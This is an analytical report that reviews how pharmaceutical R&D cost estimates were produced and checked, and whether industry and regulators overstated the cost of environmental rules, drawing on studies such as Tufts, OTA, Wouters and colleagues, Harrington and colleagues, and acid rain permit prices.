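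OTA couldn't verify the share of spending that came before human testing. Companies had reported that this was 66% of their spending on new drugs, which Tufts adjusted to 58%. Hansen's earlier survey implied 54%. OTA noted that a company could inflate this share and only an independent audit would reveal it. If the true share was 53%, the estimate falls by 12%, from $259 million to $228 million.

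OTA also couldn't find out how companies had charged the cost of laboratories and equipment to particular drugs. Accountants spread the cost of a building over many years, so much of it appears in the accounts after the company has paid for it. One firm gave OTA a hypothetical case in which this practice made the capitalised cost up to 12% too low. The survey's average phase 3 cost was $12.8 million in 1987 dollars, but costs varied so much from drug to drug that the 95% confidence interval ran from $8.2 million to $17.4 million.

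OTA thought that getting access to enough companies' accounts would be very expensive and take many years, and that the resulting estimate would probably not be lower. DiMasi and colleagues relied on this prediction in their 2005 reply to Light and Warburton. The prediction was informed, but OTA made it without seeing the accounts, and it concerned an older set of drugs. Tufts repeated most of the tests on its later data, but it ran them itself.

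The review wasn't entirely separate from the people it was reviewing either. OTA listed DiMasi among its principal contractors, and Merck's chief financial officer sat on its advisory panel, along with academics and a consumer advocate. *Call for More Reliable Costs Data on Clinical Trials*, from the advocacy group KEI (Knowledge Ecology International), tested the Tufts and OTA estimates against the tax credits US companies claimed for trials of orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. Over five years, the claims implied spending of only $3.2 million on human trials per approved orphan drug, less than 6% of what the estimates predicted.

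Tax claims are useful evidence because a company risks penalties if it inflates them. But trials for rare diseases are often small, and firms without taxable profits had little reason to claim the credit. DiMasi and colleagues noted that orphan drug credits were a very small item for large companies. KEI's figure therefore gives reason to doubt that the Tufts average applies to orphan drugs, but it is much weaker evidence about the drugs Tufts surveyed.

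The press didn't always report OTA's verdict accurately. The trade publication BioWorld wrote that OTA had found the industry's $259 million figure $65 million too high. OTA had published a lower figure, $194 million, but that was the cost after tax, and OTA had accepted the cash spending behind the $259 million. The $65 million difference came from the same disagreement about tax that later divided Tufts and its critics.

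### Reading the published accounts

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file audited financial statements and report their research spending to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2017, two cancer doctors, Prasad and Mailankody, used these filings to estimate the cost of developing ten cancer drugs without asking the companies for data. They chose companies that were bringing their first drug to market and added up everything each one spent on research while developing that drug, including spending on its own failures. The median was $648 million, according to AJMC's *Bringing Drugs to Market Costs Less Than Previously Thought, Study Finds*. With a 7% cost of capital, it was $780 million in 2018 dollars.

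The weakness is in the choice of companies. Imagine ten start-ups that each spend $100 million on one drug, and only one drug wins approval. The successful company's accounts show a cost of $100 million, but investors spent $1 billion to get that drug. In *Poorly executed analyses of drug research*, a critique from the consulting firm Bates White, Manning (2017) calculated that drugs from the ten companies actually chosen had succeeded about 23% of the time. The rate was 9.6% for all drugs entering human trials and 5.1% for cancer drugs.

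Manning argued that correcting for this would bring the result close to the Tufts estimate or above it. Simple scaling supports him, since multiplying $648 million by 23 and dividing by 5.1 gives about $2.9 billion. That overcorrects, because it assumes that a failed drug costs as much as a successful one, when many fail early and cheaply. Still, the omission is serious enough that $648 million can't be taken as the average cost of a cancer drug.

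The broadest study of this kind avoided the problem by using success rates from other sources. Wouters, McKee and Luyten, in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (2020), started with all 355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. They found usable spending data for 63, from 47 companies. Like Tufts, they included the cost of failures and a 10.5% cost of capital. They estimated a median cost of $985 million per drug and a mean of $1,336 million.

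These figures were too low because of an error in one input. The original paper put the chance of approval for a drug entering phase 2 at 35.1%, and the corrected value is 21.0%. An attentive reader could have caught the mistake, because the paper also put the chance of approval for a drug entering phase 1 at 13.8%. Together, the two rates implied that only 39% of drugs in phase 1 would ever reach phase 2 (13.8 ÷ 35.1), whereas the corrected rate implies 66%. The correction raised the estimated cost of every phase 2 trial by two-thirds. In September 2022 the journal published new results, with a median of $1,142 million and a mean of $1,559 million, each about 16% higher than before. Anyone could trace such an error because the data were public and the method was written out.

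The estimate was also sensitive to the assumed success rates. When Wouters and colleagues used rates from two other studies, the mean was $1,977 million or $2,060 million. With separate rates for each type of disease, it was $2,307 million. Merck's chief executive, Ken Frazier, made the same point in a related editorial, calling the estimates "quite sensitive" to these assumptions, as BioPharma Dive reported. Tufts' estimate is about $2,800 million in 2018 dollars, so a large part of the gap between the two studies comes from how often drugs are assumed to fail. The critics had a point here too, since researchers with ties to the industry had produced the most-cited success rates.

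The 63 drugs are also an unusual sample. The other 292 are missing mainly because companies don't publish the figures. A start-up with one or two drugs tells investors what it spends on each, because its value depends on those drugs. A large company can satisfy its auditors and the SEC by reporting one total for dozens of projects, or a total for each area of medicine. Projects also share laboratories, computers and staff, so a reader can't work out the cost of a single drug from the total. Wouters and colleagues had to exclude companies that reported only such totals, as well as private firms and companies listed only abroad. Their follow-up, *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* (2022), used the same 63 drugs because companies generally don't reveal what they spend on individual ones.

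The sample therefore overrepresented small companies and drugs that won accelerated approval, an FDA route that lets some medicines reach the market on earlier evidence. These drugs made up 22% of the sample but 12% of all approvals. Wouters and colleagues suspected that small firms run leaner operations, which would make the study's estimate too low for the industry as a whole. Data quality also varied, and they rated 23 of their estimates as high quality, 18 as medium and 22 as low.

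The filings gave Wouters and colleagues some direct evidence, for 19 drugs, about the early laboratory costs that OTA had been unable to check. In their original calculations, these costs typically made up 12.4% of the capitalised total, compared with 42.9% in Tufts' estimate. But many companies begin tracking a drug's costs only when it is nearly ready for human trials, so the filings must miss some earlier work. When the researchers assumed Tufts' share for the drugs that companies had not bought from others, the original mean rose by 35%. The true share probably lies between the two, and the filings can't narrow it much further.

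### Building the cost up from trials

Companies publicly register their clinical trials and state how many patients they will enrol and for how long. A researcher who knows the typical monthly cost per patient can use these figures to estimate a trial's cost. For example, a year-long trial with 300 patients has 3,600 patient-months, and at $10,000 each it costs $36 million. This approach can include drugs from large companies, even though those companies don't publish their costs for each drug.

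A US health department study, *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), used trial costs from public and proprietary sources to estimate that a new drug cost $172.7 million on average between 2000 and 2018, in 2018 dollars. Including failures tripled this to $515.8 million, and adding the cost of capital raised it another 70%, to $879.3 million. Tufts' out-of-pocket estimate, which also includes failures but not the cost of capital, was $1,395 million in 2013 dollars, far above the comparable $515.8 million.

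In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025), researchers at RAND, a US research institute, estimated the cost of the trials for 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million and the mean was $369 million. After adjusting for failures and the cost of capital, the median was $708 million and the mean was $1.31 billion. The adjusted mean is almost double the median because a few drugs were extremely expensive. A quarter of the drugs had adjusted costs below $247 million, and another quarter had adjusted costs above $1.42 billion.

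RAND's researchers also found that large companies spent less per patient-month than small ones, which complicates the suspicion that samples full of small firms give low estimates. Large firms may still spend more per drug because they can run bigger and longer trials.

The table puts the estimates side by side, in millions of dollars. All but the last row are in 2018 dollars.

| Study | Source of costs | Drugs | Direct cost of an approved drug | With failures and capital |
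|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts (2016) | Confidential survey | 106 | – | mean 2,800 |
| Prasad and Mailankody (2017) | Company filings | 10 | – | median 780 (own failures only) |
| Wouters and colleagues, corrected | Company filings | 63 | median 319, mean 374 | median 1,142, mean 1,559 |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Trial costs | – | mean 173 | mean 879 |
| RAND | Trial costs | 38 | median 150, mean 369 | median 708, mean 1,310 |

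The filings and RAND's trial data give nearly the same mean direct cost, $374 million and $369 million, although they cover different drugs. That agreement is some reassurance about the size of direct costs, though the health department's mean is less than half as large. Simoens and Huys (2021) reviewed published estimates in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, adjusted them to 2019 prices, and found a range of $944 million to $2,826 million per new medicine, including failures. A policymaker can be fairly confident that the average capitalised cost is roughly $1 billion to $3 billion, which is much narrower than the earlier gap between $43 million and $2.6 billion.

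The remaining threefold range matters if a government wants to judge whether a particular price is fair. *Supplementary protection certificates and their impact on access to medicines in Europe* examined three medicines whose makers held extra years of market exclusivity, to find out whether the companies needed those years to recover their research costs. A lack of published information on individual products hampered the study. An industry average can't answer that question, particularly when some drugs cost many times as much to develop as others.

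### Laws that make companies report

Governments can demand the figures for individual drugs. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some widely used medicines. The maker of a selected drug has to tell Medicare what it spent on research and how much of that it has recovered, or face a penalty of $1 million a day.

Medicare also had to define research costs, which the drug cost studies had never agreed on. For the first round, it asked companies what they had paid to acquire the drug and what they had spent on laboratory work, trials for approved uses, related drugs that failed, and other direct research. Companies had to leave out federal funding and the cost of getting approval abroad. To judge whether companies had recovered these costs, Medicare compared them with the drug's lifetime sales, worldwide and in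 the US.

Medicare counts failures among related drugs, while Tufts charges each success with a share of all the industry's failures. A company that happened to have few failures in one disease could therefore report a low figure to Medicare without contradicting the Tufts average. The Medicare figure is suited to judging whether a company has earned back what it spent on one medicine, and the Tufts average to estimating what investors must expect to spend to get another.

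The public learns little from the submissions. Medicare has to publish an explanation of each negotiated price, but the law also requires it to protect companies' proprietary information. The first round covered ten drugs, with new prices from January 2026, and the second covered 15 more, with prices from 2027. The explanations for these rounds omit the itemised research costs that outsiders would need to test an estimate, and the third round's explanations aren't due until March 2027. Medicare's staff may know more than anyone outside the industry about what large companies spent on these drugs, but other researchers can't check their work.

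The sample would be poor for estimating averages even if Medicare published everything. Medicare picks drugs it spends a great deal on, so every drug on the list is a commercial success. Their makers have usually had years of sales to recover the research costs.

Several US states have passed price transparency laws, which mostly require companies to explain large price increases or high launch prices. The required reports usually cover the current costs of making and marketing a drug rather than the full cost of developing it. Oregon's 2018 law also allowed the state to publish information that companies considered trade secrets if the public interest required it. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, sued in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, arguing that the reporting requirement violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak, and that publication would take their property without compensation.

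A federal district judge agreed with PhRMA in 2024. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. It treated the reports as commercial speech that a state may require, and rejected the claim that the publication rule was unconstitutional on its face. The ruling gives states more room to demand cost data, but it doesn't disclose any research costs, and a company could still object when a state tries to publish a particular secret.

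Internationally, governments have preferred to encourage disclosure rather than require it. In 2019 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, adopted a resolution on the transparency of medicine markets that urges countries to share the net prices they pay. The final text is much weaker on the costs of clinical trials, and supports publishing them only if the data are already public or companies provide them voluntarily.

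Some non-profit developers have volunteered their own costs. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which develops treatments for illnesses that companies neglect, has estimated that it can produce an entirely new drug for €60 million to €190 million, including failures. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, reported that its trial of shorter treatments for drug-resistant tuberculosis cost about €34 million.

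These figures show that developers can publish the cost of a trial without harming the trial, and other buyers of research can use them to compare prices. They are a poor guide to a large company's costs, because non-profits often start with compounds donated by companies and get in-kind help from partners. Non-profits also don't have to pay investors a return, and they work on different diseases.

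Large companies' costs per drug remain the least examined part of the dispute. More than 50 years after GAO first asked for them, nobody has published an independent audit that traces them to the companies' books. In 1974, GAO was willing to publish results without naming companies or drugs, which would have protected most of the secrets that the companies went to court to defend. An audit published on those terms could still check how much companies spend before human trials, which OTA couldn't verify and the filings only partly reveal.

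## Did industry overstate the cost of environmental rules?

Campaigners often accuse companies and their trade associations of forecasting ruin from rules that turn out to be cheap to comply with. People often merge this claim with another, that government agencies overestimate the cost of their own rules. An advocacy review, *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), does this in its opening paragraph, which begins with the errors of federal agencies and ends with the worries of industry. But agencies and companies have different incentives, so an agency's error is weak evidence about whether industry exaggerates.

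Three cases come up repeatedly: vinyl chloride, ozone-depleting gases, and car emission standards. In the first two, the forecast that people compare with the later cost didn't come from industry.

### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told the US government that three workers at its Louisville plant had died of a rare liver cancer. In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million of air (ppm) to 50. It then proposed that workers breathe no detectable vinyl chloride, which in practice meant a limit of about 1 ppm.

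The Manufacturing Chemists' Association had said in March that any limit below 50 ppm would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". The quotation appears on the website of the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group that collects such predictions.

Newspapers reported a figure of 2.2 million lost jobs. *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine article from August 1974, explains where it came from. The Society of the Plastics Industry had hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to estimate what would happen if every PVC resin plant in the country shut at once. The firm estimated that 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65 billion to $90 billion a year in production would be lost, because it believed users could replace very little of the plastic within a year. The figure therefore applied to the rule only if the rule would close all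 the plants.

Industry witnesses said that the proposed vinyl chloride rule would end production. Rolman (1974) reported in the Washington Post article *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High* that a vice president of Tenneco, a large manufacturer, called the proposal "unrealistic and impossible". He thought that getting exposure down to even five times the proposed limit would take two to three years and at least $10 million. The Labor Department disputed that the rule would end production, though it admitted that some marginal firms might be in danger. A union leader called the job figures "blackmail".

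OSHA limited exposure to vinyl chloride to 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, and a federal appeals court upheld the limit in January 1975, according to ELR's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975). The industry complied and went on making PVC, partly because a new "stripping" process, which reached the market within a year, let manufacturers make the resin with much less exposure to the gas.

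The usual cost comparison comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). As Harrington and colleagues summarise it, the most credible forecast for the 1 ppm limit was $1 billion, and the industry actually spent $228 million to $278 million. But the $1 billion forecast came from OSHA's technical consultant. The Cry Wolf Project gives the trade association's prediction and, directly below it, says that industry met the standard for a quarter of the anticipated cost, so most readers will assume that the anticipated cost was the industry's estimate.

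Another comparison has the same problem. A consultant to OSHA put the cost of limits milder than 1 ppm at around $100 million a year and called 1 ppm infeasible. Researchers at the Wharton School later put the cost of meeting 1 ppm at about $20 million a year. Industry was badly wrong about whether it could meet the standard, but in public it mostly argued that compliance was impossible. Apart from Tenneco's figure of $10 million for a weaker target, it gave few estimates that anyone could later compare with the actual cost.

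### Ozone-depleting chemicals

For CFCs, the researcher James Hammitt checked two cost forecasts. The research institute RAND published one in May 1986, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these gases, in September 1987. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the other in August 1988. Hammitt measured the cost by the market price of CFCs. The price rose as the US government issued fewer permits, and users who cut back had presumably found an alternative that cost less than buying CFCs at the higher price.

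RAND's cost forecast was too high overall. It was about right for CFC-113, which industry used as a solvent, but users gave up CFC-11 and CFC-12 more cheaply than RAND expected. From 1991 most new American cars had air conditioners that ran on HFC-134a, a substitute that nobody had a commercial way to produce in 1986.

EPA's 1988 cost forecast was too low, although its more pessimistic scenario was close for the 40% to 60% cuts that users made in 1990 and 1991. Hammitt attributed some of the error to governments bringing the deadlines forward, which forced users to switch before cheaper substitutes were ready.

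Harrington and colleagues rate the 1988 forecast as accurate, but they count the phase-out as an overestimate because they use the 1986 forecast, which they think had more influence on the US decision to sign the treaty. The case is good evidence that invention can make a rule cheaper, but we can learn very little from it about whether industry exaggerates, because neither forecast came from a chemical company.

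### Car emission standards

The car industry did make a forecast that can be compared with the actual cost. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, predicted that its low-emission standards would add $170 to the cost of an average car. By 1994 the board had lowered this to $114, while the industry's estimate was $788. The board's 1998 survey found that the actual cost was $83. The industry's estimate was more than nine times the actual cost, and the regulator's 1994 estimate was 37% too high.

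All of these numbers come from a talk that Tom Cackette of the board gave in July 1998, so the regulator was evaluating its own work. The $788 probably comes from Sierra Research, a consultancy hired by the car makers. Part of the gap between the two forecasts arises because Sierra and the board treated indirect costs differently. Another study, done after the standards took effect, got a very different result from Cackette's for the same reason. Still, the indirect costs would have to be nearly six times the board's $114 to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

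The pattern holds for other vehicle and fuel rules. In 2002 Anderson and Sherwood compared forecasts with later price changes for six fuel regulations and eleven vehicle standards. Most forecasts were too high, and EPA's tended to be more accurate than the industry's, according to an EPA working paper, *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011).

### Comparing industry, agency and actual costs

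The most useful evidence comes from comparing industry and agency forecasts with the eventual cost of the same rule. The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett did this for EPA in 1980, comparing forecasts of capital spending for five rules from the 1970s with the spending firms reported. Industry's forecast was too high for four of the five rules and EPA's for three, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Harrington and colleagues doubt the details, because the study used spending totals for whole sectors, and firms may have spent some of that money for reasons other than the rules.

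Hart Hodges reached a much stronger result in 1997. The early cost estimates were too high for all twelve environmental and workplace rules he studied, and more than double the later cost for eleven of them. Simpson describes these as industry's estimates, but Harrington and colleagues found that only part of the evidence in the version Hodges wrote with Eban Goodstein came from industry studies. They also objected that some of the "later costs" were newer forecasts, and that Goodstein and Hodges hadn't dealt with the baseline.

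*Mind the gap!* (2002), a study by Peter Bailey and two co-authors for the Stockholm Environment Institute, compared the cost estimates that European industries gave regulators during negotiations with what compliance later cost. By Simpson's account, industry's figures were consistently too high. In the best-known American case, acid rain, industry's early forecasts were also far above the later price of pollution permits. These studies are small and disagree about the size of the error, but all of them find that industry's estimates were too high.

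### Did the regulators overestimate too?

Harrington and colleagues compared forecast costs with later costs for 25 rules, leaving out industry's forecasts because they expected them to be biased. They consulted more than 50 experts and the published literature to find rules with both an agency forecast and a detailed later study. Four of the rules came from California and three from outside the United States. The researchers called a forecast accurate if the later cost was within 25% of it or within the forecast's own margin of error.

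| What the agency forecast | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The working paper's abstract states that total cost was underestimated for six rules, but six is the count for unit cost. The detailed results list only two rules for total cost. In the 2000 journal version, Harrington and colleagues covered 28 rules and found that total cost was overestimated for 14 and underestimated for three.

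The table also shows more overestimates than underestimates of unit cost, but most of the imbalance comes from state and foreign agencies, which overestimated it for six of their seven rules. EPA overestimated unit cost for three rules and underestimated it for four. OSHA overestimated it for three and underestimated it for two.

The two measures can differ because total cost is unit cost multiplied by the amount of pollution removed. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100 tons at $10,000 a ton, or $1 million in all. If firms remove only 40 tons, at $15,000 a ton, they spend $600,000. The agency overestimated the total by two-thirds, even though it underestimated the cost per ton by a third.

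OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million to meet the agency's 1976 standard for coke ovens, which steelmakers use to turn coal into fuel. A later survey found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they hadn't fully complied. For its 1978 standard on lead, OSHA forecast $150 million of capital expenditure, and companies had spent about $20 million by 1994. They had mostly relied on hygiene and protective gear instead of cleaning the air, and lead levels in the air still exceeded the legal limit. Harrington and colleagues judged that OSHA had underestimated the unit cost of both rules, so the low spending reflects protection that workers didn't get rather than an overstated cost of providing it.

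A wrong baseline can also inflate a cost estimate. A consultant's estimate for OSHA's 1972 asbestos rule was double the true cost because the consultant assumed that workers were breathing in more asbestos than they were. The estimated cost per unit was about right, but there was less asbestos to clean up.

Agencies, however, get most of their cost data from the companies they regulate, either directly or through contractors who hire former industry employees. An exaggerated industry figure can therefore end up in an official forecast. This could explain some of the agencies' overestimates, but Harrington and colleagues couldn't tell how many.

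Other reviews of official forecasts show a milder version of the same pattern. Simpson summarises a 2005 review by the US Office of Management and Budget and a 2006 review by MacLeod and colleagues for the British government. A dash in the table means his summary doesn't give the number.

| Review | Whose forecasts | Rules | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett (1980) | Industry | 5 | 4 | – |
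| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett (1980) | EPA | 5 | 3 | – |
| Hodges (1997) | Largely industry | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues (1999) | Agencies | 25 | 12 | 2 |
| Office of Management and Budget (2005) | Agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues (2006) | Agencies | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The budget office's result is the closest to even, but it isn't independent of Harrington and colleagues' result, since the office took nine of its cases from them. In 2006, Oosterhuis and colleagues found larger errors for EU environmental laws. For four of the five laws they could compare, the forecast was at least double the later cost.

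Morgenstern, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, later directed a new round of studies. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports nine case studies with 34 comparisons across 24 rules, and finds only "a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits". Many of the comparisons concern emissions, illness or land use, so fewer than 34 provide evidence on cost.

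The link between errors in cost and benefit estimates does fit the earlier explanation. If an agency overestimates how much pollution remains for a rule to remove, it will overestimate both the rule's cost and its benefits. In at least one of the new cases, EPA had missed reductions that firms had already made under state rules or voluntary programmes.

### Could unbiased forecasts produce this record?

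Simpson argued that regulators could be right on average and still overestimate most of the time. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. The average is $100 million, so an agency that forecasts $100 million for rules like this will be right on average but too high four times in five.

He gave reasons to expect this skew. Total cost is the product of uncertain numbers, such as the cost per plant and the number of plants, and occasionally both turn out high. If each of these two is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its maximum, the total is below its average about 60% of the time. It may also be that companies usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally fail disastrously.

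He also objected to averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost, as many reviews do. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, an unbiased forecast is $100 million. That forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it. The average ratio is 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate even though the forecast was unbiased.

His own test fitted a straight line through the data:

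actual cost = a + b × forecast cost

If forecasts are unbiased, a should be 0 and b should be 1. Using 18 rules, he found a = −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and b = 0.948 (standard error 0.084). Neither estimate differs from its unbiased value by more than chance could explain.

This is a weak test, as Simpson partly acknowledged. Only one of the 18 rules came from the EPA. Eight came from a Dutch programme whose forecasts he described as unusually accurate. They totalled just over €12 billion, which was only 13% too high. The standard error also allows a true value of b from about 0.77 to 1.13, so actual costs could be more than a fifth below forecasts without the test detecting it. Individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to eleven times it. Simpson concluded that inaccuracy may be a bigger problem with forecasts than any bias.

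The argument about skewed costs also depends on rare, very expensive rules that balance the many cheap ones, but none appear in the sample that Harrington and colleagues assembled. Agencies underestimated the total cost of only two rules, both small, while overestimates were more common among large rules. Very expensive rules may be too rare to show up among 25, but the sample doesn't support the idea that they cancel out the overestimates.

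Simpson's argument is about regulators, and he was not surprised that industry, given its incentives, overstated costs. His argument also does little to excuse the estimates that Hodges collected. A forecaster who is right on average but too high 60% of the time would overestimate the cost of all twelve of Hodges's rules only about once in 460 tries, assuming those rules were a fair sample.

### How researchers picked the cases

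The cases cited to show that industry overstated costs probably weren't typical. A researcher has more to write about when a rule cost a quarter of what people expected than when it cost about what the agency said. Vinyl chloride is the first example in *Not Too Costly, After All*, and according to Harrington and colleagues, one earlier reviewer had already called it the most blatant overestimate in his set. Collecting more examples like this can't show how often forecasts are wrong, because people choose them for being wrong.

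Harrington and colleagues worried that their own sample might be unrepresentative. Several experts told them about rules that had supposedly cost far more or less than forecast, but the researchers couldn't find detailed studies of those rules. Eight of the 25 rules in the sample used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits or fees, although such rules account for a tiny share of regulation. Agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. These rules are easier to study because permits have a market price, and the researchers added that economists take a strong interest in how incentives perform.

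For his later project, Morgenstern tried to avoid the problem by examining whole classes of regulation, but the data weren't good enough. He instead chose most of the cases through two competitions that rewarded originality and scientific merit, which are sensible criteria for funding research but don't produce a random sample.

The record also omits every rule that a government considered and dropped, and nobody can measure what those rules would have cost. Some may have been dropped because of an exaggerated forecast. If so, the known cases understate the harm that exaggeration does. Others may have been dropped because industry correctly forecast high costs, which would mean the rules that took effect were always going to be cheaper.

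EPA paid for part of the 1999 study, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there at the time. Simpson worked for the agency when he wrote his critique. Despite these ties, they disagreed. Harrington and colleagues concluded that agencies tend to overestimate total cost, while Simpson argued that nobody has shown a bias.

### Rules that cost more than forecast

The clearest recent example of a rule costing more than EPA forecast is the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires fuel companies to blend biofuels into petrol and diesel. Companies hold credits to show that they have complied, and credit prices in 2013 and 2014 implied costs up to 1,400% above EPA's forecast. Speculation probably explains some of the peak, but Morgenstern reports that average prices were also well above the forecast. Researchers who studied the programme concluded that EPA had overlooked delays in building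 the advanced biofuel industry and had not allowed for how unpredictable oil and biofuel prices are. EPA eventually relaxed the requirements.

In 1988, EPA forecast that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use, but they worked badly on potatoes. A plant virus spread, and the lost potatoes alone may have been worth more than $100 million, although potatoes had accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb use. EPA later allowed the pesticide again in some places.

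Other rules exceeded their cost forecasts by less. EPA's programme for inspecting and repairing older cars cost slightly more per vehicle and removed much less pollution than forecast. Harrington and colleagues also mention a rule requiring an extra brake light on cars, which cost about twice its forecast, but they left it out of their count because it concerned road safety.

A roughly accurate total can also hide large errors for individual industries. Ontario forecast that a programme to monitor industrial waste water would cost C$43.6 million, and it cost C$50.9 million, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the forecast for metal mining was about 248% too high, and the electricity industry paid almost twice what the province had predicted.

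### Where the charge holds

The claim that industry overstates costs has most support when companies say that a limit is impossible to meet, as with vinyl chloride, or when they forecast the cost of a rule that lets them choose how to comply, as with the California car standards. Under such a rule, forecasters usually underestimate what firms will invent.

The accusation that industry overstates costs has the least support when a rule depends on a product that nobody yet makes in quantity, as with advanced biofuels, or removes a product whose substitutes turn out to be poor, as with aldicarb. Industry warnings about such rules deserve to be taken seriously, because the official cost forecast may be far too low.

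For ordinary EPA and OSHA rules, the agency's forecast of unit cost is about as likely to be too low as too high, so there is no good case for a standard discount on government figures. The case for discounting industry figures is stronger, but nobody knows how large the discount should be. The car makers' estimate was off by a factor of nine, according to the regulator, while in the 1980 study industry's errors were only somewhat larger than EPA's.

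A high forecast from industry doesn't prove dishonesty. Harrington and colleagues point out that a company has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting a rule that may never pass. If a regulator asks what the rule would cost, the company may quote the price of equipment it could buy today.

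## How were the real costs of environmental rules established?

After an environmental rule takes effect, researchers have three main ways to find out what it cost. If the rule lets firms trade permits to pollute, the permit price shows the cost of the last ton they cut. Researchers can also compare the forecast cost with the records of individual plants, or use a confidential survey in which firms tell the government what they spend on pollution control.

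### A market price: acid rain

In the 1980s Congress considered more than seventy bills to cut sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain. In September 1989 Edward Addison, president of the electricity company Southern Company, told a House subcommittee that the acid rain section of one bill could cost customers $5.5 billion a year until 2000 and $7.1 billion a year in the decade after. *Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, an article from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, quotes his testimony. The figures came from Temple, Barker & Sloane, a consulting firm hired by the utilities' trade association.

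*Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits* (Burtraw 1998) reports that the firm's earlier forecasts had also been higher than the government's. A 1983 bill would have forced the fifty dirtiest plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas. The firm forecast that this would cost $11.5 billion a year, and the government's Office of Technology Assessment forecast $7.9 billion. For a more flexible bill in 1986, the firm forecast $7.5 billion, and government forecasts ranged from $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion.

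In 1990 Congress passed a law capping power plants' emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The government gave plants permits, each good for one ton, which they could trade or save for later. The programme covered the dirtiest plants from 1995 and nearly all fossil-fuel plants from 2000.

If a permit costs $100, a plant that can cut another ton for $80 will do so and sell its spare permit, making $20. A plant whose next ton would cost $150 to cut will buy a permit instead and save $50. Both keep adjusting until cutting one more ton would cost each of them about $100. Even companies that exaggerate their costs to Congress have no reason to overpay for permits, so the price measures this marginal cost without anyone inspecting their accounts.

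| Permit price | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|
| Industry forecast, as the head of EPA quoted it in 1997 | 1,500 |
| Forecast for EPA in 1990, for the programme in 2010 | 579–760 |
| Early forecasts for 1995–99 | 250–500 |
| EPA's auction in 1996 | 66 |
| Most of 1997 | 100–110 |
| Peak in 2005 | more than 1,200 |
| EPA's auction in 2012 | 0.56 |

In 1997 Carol Browner, then head of EPA, contrasted the $1,500 forecast with permits selling for less than $100. Burtraw thought this fifteenfold gap was badly exaggerated, because long-run forecasts describe costs around 2010, when firms would have used up their saved permits. A firm can buy a permit today and keep it, so today's price should equal the future cost minus the interest the firm gives up by waiting. At 8% a year, a cost of $291 in 2010 is worth roughly $100 in 1997, about what permits sold for. He found that, on a fair comparison, the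 programme's expected cost had fallen by almost half since 1990.

Cheap coal explains much of that fall. Plants could comply by burning coal with less sulphur, and the cheapest came from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, a long way from most power plants. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own rates, and the cost of hauling this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions from the plants in the programme were already falling before it began. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes about a third of the early cuts to railway deregulation and two-thirds to the programme.

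Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, estimated how each plant's costs changed with fuel prices and technology. Over the decade before 1995, cheaper fuel lowered the cost of cutting another ton of sulphur dioxide by about $200, and technical improvements lowered it by almost $50. In 1986, the utilities' consultants had instead expected extra demand to make low-sulphur coal more expensive.

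The rule's design still mattered, because it let plants change the type of coal they burned. Carlson and colleagues estimated that forcing plants to install scrubbers would have cost almost $1.6 billion a year more than the cheapest way of meeting the cap. They estimated that a uniform limit on emission rates, which also lets plants change coal, would have cost $784 million a year more than the cheapest way.

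A permit price can also be a poor measure of actual costs. A survey of what utilities spent in 1995 found an average of $210 per ton cut, when permits cost about $90. In a well-run market, the average should be below the permit price, because no firm pays more to cut a ton than a permit costs. But many utilities had cut their own emissions without considering the market, and some state regulators had favoured scrubbers to protect local coal miners' jobs.

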